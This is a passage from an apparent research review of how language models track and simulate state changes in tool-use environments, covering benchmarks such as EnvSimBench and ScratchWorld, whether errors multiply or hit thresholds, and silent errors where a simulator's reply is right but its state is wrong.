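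EnvSimBench puts the tool's code in the prompt, so the more comparable test is Lin's repeat of the synthetic items with the program visible. Every model improved, by 22.3 to 51.7 points. GPT-5.6 Sol moved from third place to first with 55.4%, and the lowest score was 41.9%. A model's skill at guessing rules was therefore a poor predictor of its skill at following them. The test did not include the real projects, many of which would be hard to fit into a prompt, so it is unknown how far the 0.0% would rise.

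Even with the program in view, the best model scored far below the virtual machine's 100%. This matters for the claim about EnvSimBench because its state match gives no credit for a partly correct answer. ScratchWorld gives partial credit and tests newer models, which still miss a large part of what changes. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong fields. When a model named a field that had changed, it usually computed the value correctly, and requiring the right value lowered F1 by at most 6.1 points. This rests on 17 items.

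Two other ScratchWorld tests show how a model can appear accurate by predicting very little. In one, the models had to decide whether a particular event would occur during a series of actions and, if so, trace its cause. The event occurred in 60 of the 120 cases, so always answering "no" would score 50%. The models scored between 50.0% and 52.5%. In 840 answers they predicted an event only 12 times, and 10 of those were right. They also scored 96.7% to 100% on not inventing causes for events that never happened, which is easy for a model that hardly ever predicts an event.

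The other test asked for the final state after a series of actions. After 20 actions, the models got 88.3% to 94.5% of all fields right. On hidden fields, such as variables that never appear on the screen, they got 76.3% to 87.5% right. As the number of actions rose from 2 to 20, average accuracy fell by 6.9 points over all fields and by 14.2 points over the hidden ones. Copying alone scored 91.4% on a similar set of items, so accuracy over all fields shows little about how well the models followed events.

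### When models change what should stay the same

The results on unchanged items in ScratchWorld differ sharply from those in EnvSimBench. On 50 synthetic one-step items in which the action had no effect, the seven models' accuracy ranged from 46% to 100%. Kimi-K3, at 46%, predicted a change that did not happen in 27 of the 50. Evidently, not every recent model preserves the state reliably.

The hidden program probably explains much of the difference. The code of a lookup proves that nothing will change, but a model that can't see the code must predict the result from the key press alone, and in most games a key press changes something.

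A model that readily guesses that something changed will find more of the real changes but also invent more. Lin saw this trade-off most clearly in 160 counterfactual items, which ask what would have happened if, for example, a character had started somewhere else. Something changed in 33 of these items and nothing changed in the other 127.

| Model | F1, one step | Unchanged correct, one step | F1, counterfactual | Unchanged correct, counterfactual |
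|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.3% | 46% | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | 94% | 34.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0% | 80% | 33.7% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | at least 94% | 19.7% | 100% |

Kimi-K3 was the best at finding counterfactual changes but got only 37.0% of the unchanged items right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got every unchanged item right but found far fewer changes. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.75, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed and 0 means they are unrelated.

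With seven models, a correlation of −0.75 falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% threshold, and Lin presents it only as a description. The one-step scores give a weaker correlation, about −0.4, partly because Opus 5 did well on both measures, which shows that the trade-off is not inevitable. The balance can also change within a single model. Opus 5's accuracy on unchanged one-step items rose from 56% to 94% as its reasoning effort increased.

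So in EnvSimBench, a score on unchanged calls is informative only alongside a score on changed ones. On the one-step items, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is hard to distinguish from a program that always answers "no change". Opus 5 has a similar score on unchanged items but clearly does more than always give that answer.

### Errors that accumulate in untouched variables

Keeping variables unchanged is also harder over a long history. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) followed these errors entry by entry. The tests used the ChatGPT of 2023, so they have little bearing on how current models perform. They are useful for their method, which separates the variables that a step changes from those it should leave unchanged.

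The task had ten boxes and ten keys. Each step involved opening one box and taking the key inside, which changed 2 of 20 entries. After two worked examples and a series of further steps, ChatGPT had to list all 20 entries. It got 92% of the entries right, but got the whole list right in only 22% of cases.

Yang then asked for the full list after every step and compared each answer with the one before it. Two kinds of error grew rapidly as the steps went on. ChatGPT carried earlier mistakes forward, and it changed correct entries to wrong ones when the latest step didn't involve them. Sometimes it corrected a wrong entry without any reason in the text, so some of the correct entries were right by luck.

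This pattern is partly arithmetic, since each step leaves 18 of the 20 entries untouched and most new errors would fall among those even if ChatGPT handled every entry equally badly. But that doesn't explain why ChatGPT changed correct entries at all when the step didn't involve them. The length of the history also contributed. When Yang skipped some early steps and gave ChatGPT the state they led to, the share of completely correct lists rose from 22% to 46%. EnvSimBench removes this source of error by always supplying the current state, so its near-perfect scores on unchanged calls are no reason to expect the same from a simulator that has to keep track of the state itself.

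### Actions that did not happen

A text can also mention a change only to deny it. Suppose Emma picks up a book and later does not place it on the shelf. The denied action changes nothing, so she still has the book. *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCST, a benchmark built around such sentences. It has 100,847 questions about short stories set in places such as offices, hospitals and shops. The model reads the whole story and answers one question about the final state.

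The researchers compared matched stories with and without negated actions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 49.3% when the stories included negated actions, and four other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also lost between 23 and 24 points. The researchers examined a sample of 500 errors by hand and found that the most common type, at 47%, was treating a negated action as if it had happened. People scored 94.3% on the benchmark overall, and only 11% of their mistakes came from overlooking a negation.

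Prompting the models to treat the state as unchanged after any action containing "does not" or "did not" did not help much. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 54.2% to 59.3% with this instruction, but asking it to reason step by step had already raised it to 58.1%. In 21% of the failed attempts with written reasoning, the model's output identified an action as negated but still updated the state for it.

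The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. If the negated actions made the stories longer, length could explain some of the loss. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell from 74.2% on stories with 3 to 5 actions to 35.1% on those with 18 to 25. Five models of different strength lost almost exactly the same number of points, which is surprising. The benchmark appeared in July 2026, but the models tested on it are from 2024 or earlier.

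A rejected tool call in EnvSimBench resembles a negated action because both name a change that does not take place. All seven newer models got the state right on all 20 rejected calls. Besides being newer, these models were given the code and the current state, had only one operation to process, and could answer with an empty list. Testing the same models on negated actions, with and without these aids, would show which aids matter.

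## Whether accuracy falls at a threshold or errors multiply

The word "cliff" suggests that a model copes with a certain number of changes and then fails at one more. But state match requires every change to be right, so it would fall quickly even without such a limit. Suppose a model gets each change right with probability p, and a mistake on one change makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting all k changes right is then

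p × p × … × p = p^k

If a model makes each change correctly with probability p = 0.8, independently of the others, its chance of getting every change right is 80% for one change, 64% for two, 33% for five and 11% for ten. The score falls even though the model is as accurate on the tenth change as on the first.

If errors multiply, each additional change multiplies the score by the same p, the probability of getting one change right, so the first drop in percentage points is the largest and later drops get smaller. With a threshold, the score would instead stay fairly high until k, the number of simultaneous changes, reached some value, and then fall sharply. That can happen only if p gets worse as k grows.

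### An earlier dispute about strict scores

Researchers had already debated a similar question about "emergent abilities", skills that small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly seem to have. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that strict scoring causes many of these jumps in performance. For example, if three models of increasing size get 50%, 70% and 90% of the digits right in a sum with a five-digit answer, they get the whole answer right about 3%, 17% and 59% of the time. But their average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

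Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models with multiplication and addition problems. When they counted only exact answers, the models' ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by how many corrections each answer needed, the improvement was gradual. They found that exact accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as p^k predicts. They acknowledge that errors are not independent and use the formula as an approximation.

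Later work found that some jumps remain under a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training. Performance still jumped at a certain point when the score was the probability the model gave to the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that, at each size, differed only in their random starting point. At some sizes, the models split into those that could add longer numbers than they had trained on and those that could not, and the two groups remained distinct under a continuous score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

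Partial credit can also mislead. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Similarly, an agent that gets four out of five changes right in a simulated database still ends up with a wrong state.

The dispute was about what happens as models grow or train for longer, whereas EnvSimBench compares calls with different numbers of changes for the same model. Strict scoring can make a smooth improvement in p look sudden. If p is constant as k rises, however, strict scoring can explain why scores are low at k = 5, but not why they would stay flat and then drop there.

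### Multiplication applied to the EnvSimBench scores

The table below compares p^k with the state matches that Liu and colleagues report for their expanded set. The two calculated columns are not in their paper.

| k | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Calculated, p = 0.81 | Calculated, p = 0.65 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 39% | 66% | 42% | 37% | 36% |
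| 3 | 30% | 53% | 27% | 23% | 24% |
| 4 | 17% | 43% | 18% | 13% | 18% |
| 5 | 5% | 35% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 6 | 6% | 28% | 8% | 6% | 6% |

If Gemini had handled every change as well as it handled single ones, it would have scored 35% at k = 5 instead of 5%. With p = 0.65, the formula comes within three points of its score at k = 2, 3, 4 and 6, and is seven points too high at k = 5. So most of Gemini's decline from two changes on looks like multiplication at a lower p, but the drop from one change to two needs another explanation. A rough match is expected because 0.65 was chosen to fit the scores, though this one value does fit several of them.

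GPT-5.4, Claude and MiniMax-M2.7 each scored 65% on single changes, so the formula can use p = 0.65 without fitting. It predicts 42% at k = 2, and the three models scored between 35% and 37%. With 100 calls, chance alone could easily explain a gap of that size. The drop beyond the formula's prediction is large only for the three models that did best on single changes, which are Gemini, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5. Qwen3.5 scored 38% where its single-change accuracy predicts 53%, and GLM-5 scored 36% where its single-change accuracy predicts 50%.

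Six of the seven models scored between 35% and 39% at k = 2, although their single-change scores ranged from 65% to 81%. If the models' errors were independent, the better models should have stayed further ahead. The narrow range suggests that all the models fail many of the same k = 2 calls and that most of them solve roughly the same remaining ones. One published k = 2 example marks a task as completed and records the completion time, which is a runtime value. If such calls are common, the good fit of p^k for GPT-5.4 and Claude is partly a coincidence. Comparing the models' answers call by call would settle this, but the published tables give only totals.

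### When each part gets harder as the number of parts grows

The drop may also occur because a model handles each change less well when it must make others at the same time. The closest direct test used a different task. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models the same writing task with one to ten instructions, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, and programming tasks with one to six instructions about style. A program checked each instruction separately. This design varied the number of instructions without changing the underlying task.

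Harada and colleagues then predicted how often a model would follow all the instructions by multiplying its success rates on the individual ones. They made one prediction from rates measured when each instruction appeared alone, and another from rates measured when it appeared alongside the others. The table gives the average error of each prediction.

| Task and number of instructions | Error using rates measured alone | Error using rates measured together |
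|---|---|---|
| Writing, 5 | 21 points | 4 points |
| Writing, 10 | 34 points | 2 points |
| Programming, 3 | 15 points | 5 points |
| Programming, 6 | 31 points | 1 point |

Multiplying success rates therefore predicts accuracy well, but only with the lower rates that apply when a model has several instructions to follow. Gemini's EnvSimBench scores follow the same pattern, with p = 0.81 for one change and about 0.65 for several.

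The loss may come from particular combinations of instructions rather than their number. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code short enough 99% of the time when this was the only style instruction, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. One of the other instructions was to add a software licence notice, which would conflict with the length limit if the model pasted it in as long lines. The models in this part of the study date from 2024 or earlier, and following instructions is not the same as predicting changes, so the result shows only that p can fall in this way.

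### The break between four and five changes

The best evidence that accuracy falls more sharply than it would if errors multiplied comes from a small model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. On the original set, it got 80% of calls right at k = 1, 36% at k = 2, 44% at k = 3, 40% at k = 4, 2% at k = 5 and 8% at k = 6. With 50 calls each at k = 4 and k = 5, the number of correct answers fell from 20 to one.

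Multiplying errors would almost never produce a fall this steep. If errors multiply, a score of 40% on four changes implies that the model gets each change right with probability p = 0.795 (0.795^4 = 0.40). It should then get all five changes right on about 32% of calls, or 16 of the 50. Even if its true accuracy on four changes were only 28%, the bottom of the 95% Wilson interval, it should get about ten of the 50 calls right with five changes. A score of one or zero would then occur in about one of every 5,000 sets of 50 calls.

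Many models returned empty lists at k = 5 and above, which also contradicts independent errors. If errors were independent and p = 0.65, a model would miss all five changes only 0.5% of the time (0.35^5). An empty list more likely comes from a single mistake that loses every change at once, such as wrongly concluding that the code will reject the call.

Several results suggest that accuracy may drop at k = 5 because those calls are a different kind of task, rather than because models can handle only four changes. On the original set, accuracy also fell sharply for six of the seven untuned models, from 16–30% at k = 4 to 4% or less at k = 5. The fine-tuned model was more accurate than all of them at k = 4, but its accuracy dropped at the same point. If the cause were a limit on how many changes a model can handle, a better model should reach that limit at a higher k.

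Scores fall less sharply on the expanded set, from 11–19% at k = 4 to 1–6% at k = 5. If errors multiplied, Gemini would score about 11% at k = 5. A limit within the models should not depend much on which calls the researchers selected. DeepSeek-V3.2 got no calls right at k = 3 but 11 right at k = 4, so something other than the count must have made the k = 3 calls harder for it.

Runtime values alone could cause a sharp drop in accuracy. Just one brings the product of the per-change accuracies close to zero, however well the model handles the other four changes. Both of the k = 5 calls that Liu and colleagues describe in detail contain such a value, but they do not report how many of the other k = 5 calls do. The evidence so far favours explaining the drop by the kind of call rather than by a limit on how many changes the model can handle. Counting the runtime values in the published dataset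 would be a simple way to test this.

### Ten dates and one password

The recovery at k = 7 is easier to explain. Liu and colleagues examined the 15 calls, out of 50 with 7 to 12 changes, that at least one model got right. All 15 were "bulk-uniform" operations, in which one call makes many changes of the same form.

One of these calls blocks a rental property from 1 to 10 May 2025. Like the library's ten-day closure, this adds ten near-identical calendar entries, so the model only has to recognize the rule and count through the dates. Another call overwrites ten fields of a single reservation. The new values differ, but they all appear in the call, so the model only has to copy them.

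By contrast, the call `verify_otp`, which checks a one-time password, updates five fields (k = 5) in three parts of the state, including the number of attempts, whether the password has been used, and the time of the last verification. In these "mixed" updates, the model has to find a separate line of code for each field and work out its value, and it can't infer one field's value from another's.

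Multiplying per-entry accuracies treats each entry in both calls as a separate chance to fail, which is wrong for the calendar, where one rule determines every date. A better description of a bulk-uniform call is r × q^k, where r is the chance that the model finds the rule, q is the chance that it then writes each entry correctly, and k is the number of entries. If r = 0.8 and q = 0.99, the model gets all ten dates right 72% of the time. If it had to derive each date separately, with a chance p = 0.65 of getting each one right, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time.

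The published percentages imply that the six models in this part of the analysis, which excludes Qwen, gave 11 right answers in total on the 11 calls with ten changes (k = 10). All six got the calendar call right and five got the reservation call right, which accounts for all 11 answers. Apparently, no model got any of the other nine calls right. A score of 18% at k = 10 is therefore an average over calls that differ greatly in difficulty.

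A mixture like this also explains why accuracy never reaches zero. With p = 0.65, Gemini should get 0.6% of calls right at k = 12, but it got 8% on the expanded set. If one call in ten were uniform, with each entry right 99% of the time, those calls alone would contribute 8.9%. On the original set, six of the seven models scored higher on calls with 7 to 12 changes than on calls with 3 to 6, but on the expanded set, scores were lower on average at the larger counts.

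Liu and colleagues identified the uniform operations by looking at the calls that models got right. They do not report how many uniform calls every model got wrong, which they would also need to measure how much uniformity helps. Their explanation fits the examples well, but it does not yet predict how a model will do on a new uniform call.

The number of changes (k) is hard to separate from the kind of change because both depend on the tool. A tool that edits one setting usually has k = 1. A tool that completes a business transaction may update several records and add a log entry, so k is about 5. Larger values often come from loops or from tools that overwrite a whole record. Increasing k therefore means switching to different tools.

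A cleaner experiment would keep the tool the same and vary only the number of changes. The calendar tool could block from one to 12 dates. A second tool could update from one to 12 unrelated fields, each with its own rule and no runtime values. Errors would be multiplying if the second tool's accuracy fell steadily, whereas there would be a threshold if accuracy stayed level up to four fields and dropped sharply at five. EnvSimBench does not include this comparison.

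### Longer answers and longer histories

Studies that vary length within a single task have found both thresholds and multiplying errors. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to track a state through 5 to 50 operations. The state was a 3 × 3 grid in one task and a set of seven variables in another. In both tasks, the formula p^N, where p is the probability of getting each operation right and N is the number of operations, explained more than 90% of the variation in accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had p = 0.987 on the variables task, which predicts 52% accuracy after 50 operations. Its measured accuracy was 55%.

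A third task comes closer to simultaneous change. It involved alliances and rivalries between ten agents, and each new relationship could change many others, all of which the models had to update at every step. They failed on 1,953 of 2,000 attempts. Claude, the best of the five, got 35% right after five steps and 5% after ten. Its fitted per-step accuracy (p) of 0.863 predicts 48% and 23%, so multiplying a constant p for each step describes this task poorly. The models also had to reason through chains of relationships, so these results do not isolate the effect of the number of changes.

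Results from *seqBench* (2025), which measures how accuracy falls as the number of steps in a solution grows, also fit the idea that errors multiply. Every model tested lost a nearly constant percentage of its remaining accuracy with each step. The loss was about 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 46% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found a sharper decline. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to repeat one operation many times in a single answer. In the simplest task, the models had to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. This closely resembles a bulk-uniform update because every entry changes by the same rule and none depends on another.

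Accuracy stayed almost perfect for short strings and then fell to near zero around a certain length. Hou and colleagues rejected independent errors for all 19 combinations of model and task. They describe the pattern with

accuracy = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

Here N is the length, β₀ is the initial error rate per item and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each added item. If α = 1, the rate is constant and errors multiply. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Even an α slightly above 1 greatly lowers accuracy in a long answer. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.05, accuracy is 98% at 10 items, 58% at 50 and 2% at 80. With α = 1, accuracy at 80 items would be 92%.

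Other formulas with a sharp drop fit about as well, and Hou and colleagues do not settle what causes the drop. It came at lengths from 7 to 344, depending on the model and task. So accuracy can fall at a threshold even when every change is of the same kind, but the threshold varies so widely that these results give no reason to expect one at five changes.

### A phase transition in the number of tracked variables

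Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, looked directly for a threshold. They compare an agent's failure to water boiling: the water looks much the same as it warms until it reaches a critical temperature. In their main test, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers to reach a series of goals. A program records the true state after every move, while the agent updates its own written record from what it observes.

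Song and Cai varied two properties of the puzzle, state size and state dependency. State size is the number of rooms, containers and items the agent has to track. State dependency is the number of conditions in the current state that each goal depends on. They tested sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times.

A drop in success between two neighbouring combinations counted as a cliff only if a statistical test showed, at the 1% significance level, that the true drop was larger than 30 percentage points. With 100 runs per combination, an observed fall from 90% to 50% would not pass, because a true drop of 30 points could produce a fall that large more than 1% of the time.

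Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at size 5 and never at sizes 20 and 40. If errors multiplied across the tracked variables, accuracy would fall much less. A perfect score on 100 runs implies a true success rate of at least about 97%. At size 20, with four times as many variables, this would drop to 0.97^4, or 89%. If the puzzle also took four times as many steps, it would drop to 0.97^16, or 61%. However, each run ends after 40 steps, so a large puzzle could also fail because the agent runs out of moves.

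Song and Cai then tested more sizes, with dependency fixed at 1, to find the size at which accuracy drops for each of four models. Their estimates of these sizes lie between whole numbers.

| Model | Critical state size |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 9.8 |

They write that stronger models reach the limit later, but GPT-4o reached it before the smaller gpt-4o-mini. All four models used the same arrangement of prompts and memory, which may suit some models better than others.

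The way the puzzle was chosen also made a sharp drop more likely. Song and Cai ran small pilot tests on three environments and selected the only one in which success fell steadily with dependency and dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring levels for both models tested. They later found sharp drops in the other two environments, which involved navigating between rooms and chains of tool calls, though the position and shape of the drop differed between environments.

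Within a run, the failure was more gradual. Near the boundary, the agent's record of the state usually went wrong before the agent made its first invalid move, typically two steps earlier. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the object puzzle, the record's agreement with the true state averaged 84% three steps before the invalid move, 68% two steps before, 51% one step before and 39% at the move. This decline is not visible when each run is scored only as a success or failure.

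These results come from multi-step tracking, and three of the four models date from 2024. Song and Cai also varied how many variables the agent had to track, not how many changed at once. Moving one object probably changes only a few variables, however many the agent is tracking. A collapse at 14 tracked variables is therefore not evidence of a limit of four simultaneous changes.

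## Which changes models miss, and when the reply hides the error

A state match of 0 can mean a model missed one change or all of them. For `verify_otp`, the one-time password call with five changes, Liu and colleagues show each model's answer field by field. A tick means the model predicted both the field and its new value.

| Model | Verified flag | Time | Attempts | Password used | Session | Reply |
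|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | ✓ | wrong value | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| GLM-5 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| GPT-5.4 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

All seven models scored 0, but their answers differed widely. Apart from the time, which comes from a clock, each model had four fields to predict, and together they got 19 of 28 right. Qwen3.5 got all four right and also listed the time, but its value was 34 seconds late. If the comparison had ignored the time, only Qwen3.5 would have matched perfectly.

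DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 gave the same three fields and left out the verified flag and the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that models favour the fields whose names stand out most in the text, but did not test this. Or the two missing fields may belong to the same record, in which case each model overlooked one record rather than two unrelated fields.

GPT-5.4 listed no changes and was the only model with a wrong reply. It probably concluded that the call would fail.

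### Missing records and plausible guesses

GPT-5.4 gave the best answer on `return_equipment`, the call that resembles the library's return. It got the four updated fields right and added the log record, but it had to make up the record's identifier, which the software generates at runtime. Its state match was 0, the same as for its empty list on `verify_otp`. The other five models that Liu and colleagues describe left out the log record.

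Liu and colleagues looked at failed predictions for calls with three or more changes. When the call should have added something to the state, models left out the addition 68–79% of the time. Liu and colleagues say models left out changes to existing entries much less often, but they report no figure. The 68–79% range covers only failed predictions, presumably including empty lists, which leave out every change. The rate over all calls is therefore lower.

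GPT-4 had similar trouble with environment-driven changes in the text games, but in EnvSimBench the model should be able to read the line that writes the log record.

Claude, Gemini, GLM-5 and MiniMax also gave the returned equipment the same wrong status. Liu and colleagues describe this value as plausible for equipment but absent from the code. A model would make the same kind of error in the library example if it wrote "returned" where the code writes "available". Liu and colleagues think models follow general knowledge over the code when the required value is "not directly readable" from it.

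### What the prompt may leave out

That remark raises a doubt about the test, because a model can follow only the code it sees. Liu and colleagues say the prompt contains the state, the call and the called tool's implementation, but they do not print an example. The tools belong to larger classes and can call one another, and a complete prompt would show whether it includes the other code a tool relies on. In the messaging application, for example, `send_message` relies on a separate function to check phone numbers. If the prompt held only the lines of `send_message`, a model would have to guess what the other function returns, so some of the errors that Liu and colleagues treat as inventions could be reasonable guesses about unseen code.

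The doubt matters most for calls that models wrongly reject. The call `add_observations` submits three wildlife sightings by different observers, about 11.6 days apart, and the software accepts all three. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them because they treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid, although the valid range is −90 to 90. Liu and colleagues report that neither rule appears in the tool's code.

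They also write that every model rejected this call, but their table of answers shows that Claude and MiniMax accepted it, sent the correct reply and created three records with the wrong observers and times. The three records have the same form, so this bulk-uniform update should have been fairly easy, yet no model got it right.

Oddly, three models from different developers produced the same made-up error about latitudes. Programs that handle coordinates often check their range, but an ordinary check would have accepted these values, so even if the models learned this pattern, it would not fully explain the error. Something in the prompt may have caused the error in all three, such as a call to a checking function whose code was missing.

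Missing code cannot explain every wrong rejection. In one case, the call `complete_task` marks task T-002 as completed, and the prompt lists the task as "in progress" with no completion time. DeepSeek predicted an error message that the task was already completed, and MiniMax predicted that the task did not exist. Both predictions contradict the prompt. Gemini predicted that the task depended on something unfinished. Liu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek relied on how task software usually behaves, since many such programs return an error if a task is completed twice.

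Models sometimes add changes as well. Given a call to analyze one Japanese stock, Toyota, DeepSeek updated Toyota correctly but also made up a full analysis of Sony. Its reply mentions two stocks and its predicted state contains two analyses, so the two agree with each other but not with the call. Liu and colleagues present this as a reply that contradicts its own state changes. Claude's scheduled workout, which appeared in its reply but not in its list of changes, is a better example of that.

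### Values that no model could know

`verify_otp`, `return_equipment` and `complete_task` also each write a clock time or a generated identifier that the model never receives, so no model could have matched the resulting state except by luck.

Such fields appear in 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes, depending on the model. GPT-5.4, for example, failed on 202 of these 250 calls, and about 57 of the failures (28%) involved a runtime value. If no model can get those 57 right, the highest possible score is about 77%. GPT-5.4 scored 19%, and leaving out the 57 calls raises its score only to 25% (48 of 193).

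At least 70% of each model's failures therefore need another explanation. Runtime values alone probably caused well under a quarter, because a model can also fail on such a call for other reasons, as six of the seven models did on `verify_otp`.

Runtime values cannot explain all of GPT-5.4's failures on calls with five or six changes. The model got 95 of these 100 calls wrong, so even if all 57 runtime calls were in this group, 38 failures would remain. Runtime values could still account for all 49 failures on calls with exactly five changes, because Liu and colleagues do not break down the 57 runtime calls by number of changes.

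The count may be too high. If all of these values were unpredictable, every model would fail on the same calls and have the same number of such failures. The percentages correspond to 55 to 58 calls for five of the six models in this analysis, but to only 47 or 48 for Gemini. Gemini is very unlikely to have guessed nine clock times to a fraction of a second, so the count probably includes some times that a model could copy from the call or the state. In that case, the highest possible score is a little above 77%.

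Exact comparison also penalizes a wrong time as much as a missing one, which makes little sense for a simulator. A simulated system has no real clock, so any plausible time will do as long as later replies use the same one. Qwen3.5's time would have been good enough, while the other six models would have left the user's last verification time unchanged. The test could avoid this problem by giving the model the clock reading and any generated identifiers, or by accepting any value in the right format.

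### Right reply, wrong state

In the `verify_otp` example, six models sent exactly the right reply but got the state wrong. This error is silent because the agent receives the same message the real tool would have sent, so it can't tell from the message that the simulated database is wrong.

The table gives the share of wrong states in the original set that came with a correct reply. Liu and colleagues do not include Qwen3.5.

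| k | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 81% | 100% | 60% | 14% | 18% |
| 2 | 89% | 78% | 89% | 70% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 86% | 82% | 84% | 72% | 19% | 0% |
| 4 | 85% | 87% | 66% | 63% | 35% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 75% | 79% | 73% | 27% | 22% |
| 6 | 58% | 58% | 23% | 72% | 9% | 29% |

At k = 5, GLM-5 got 49 of 50 states wrong, but its reply was correct in 44 of those 49 cases. The percentages at k = 1 are less reliable because they are based on few failures. For example, Gemini's 100% is eight out of eight.

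Liu and colleagues describe these results inconsistently. They write that 60–100% of the failures of DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were silent at every k, but at k = 6 the figure is 58% for DeepSeek and GLM-5 and 23% for Gemini. Elsewhere they give 50–64% for the same four models on all calls with three or more changes, but their tables imply at least 69% for GPT-5.4 and at least 75% for GLM-5.

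The expanded set shows the same pattern. At k = 5, DeepSeek matched 85% of the replies but only 1% of the states, so at least 84% of its predictions were silent errors.

### Do badly formatted replies help?

Claude and MiniMax made far fewer silent errors in the original set because they often left out the wrapper around the reply. Liu and colleagues conclude that if a training system treats a malformed reply as a warning, it will notice more of these two models' errors, so they may be safer simulators than models with better-formatted replies.

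A warning is useful only if it appears more often when something is wrong. The published percentages let us check this for Claude on the 250 calls with one to six changes.

| Claude's reply | State right | State wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1 | 29 |
| Did not match | 43 | 177 |

The state was wrong in 80% of the calls with a faulty reply and in 97% of those with a correct one. A warning triggered by faulty replies would have flagged 220 of the 250 calls, including 43 of the 44 where Claude got the state right. It would have caught most of the errors, but only because it flagged nearly every call.

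Detecting a mismatch is also difficult in practice because it requires the correct reply, and a simulator is supposed to make running the real tool unnecessary. A program could check the format alone, but it could just as easily add the missing wrapper, which would turn the visible errors into silent ones. In the expanded set, most of Claude's replies were already well formed. At k = 5, Claude matched 65% of the replies and 3% of the states, so at least 62% of its predictions were silent errors.

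### What happens to the agent

Suppose an agent practises in a simulated library where each member may borrow up to three books. Member M3 has three, and the agent's task is to return B7 and borrow B9. The agent returns B7 and the simulator replies "Book B7 returned", but leaves the loan count at 3. When the agent tries to borrow B9, the simulator refuses because M3 has reached the limit. The agent acted correctly but gets no reward, because a check of the final database finds no loan of B9. Training then makes the agent less likely to repeat the correct sequence.

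The opposite can happen if the training system bases the reward on the replies. If the task was only to return B7, the correct reply earns the full reward while the loan count stays wrong. Liu and colleagues mention both a corrupted reward and a reward that looks normal while the state is wrong, and which one occurs depends on how the system calculates the reward. They did not compare an agent trained in a faulty simulator with one trained on real code, so the size of the harm is unknown.

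Silent errors are even harder to find when the simulator is only a conversation because, as Song and colleagues point out, it has no persistent store of the state. A missing log record then leaves no trace until a later reply depends on it.

With real tools, the software makes every change whether or not the agent expects it, and a program can inspect the database to score the agent. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) describes two benchmarks that work this way. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard compares the state of simulated services with a reference after each of the user's turns. AppWorld checks the final database of nine applications with tests that also catch unintended changes. But the agent receives mainly the tools' replies, so it can act on outdated information even when the database is correct.

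### Business software with hidden workflows

In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a practice version of ServiceNow, which organisations use to manage equipment, user accounts and support requests. The practice version has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which change additional records when certain conditions are met. The agents cannot see these rules.

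One workflow lowers a user's security clearance if they have more than three assets, such as laptops. Another removes any asset that requires a higher clearance than the user has. When an agent assigns a fourth asset, it receives a success message, but the software also lowers the user's clearance and may then remove an asset the user already had.

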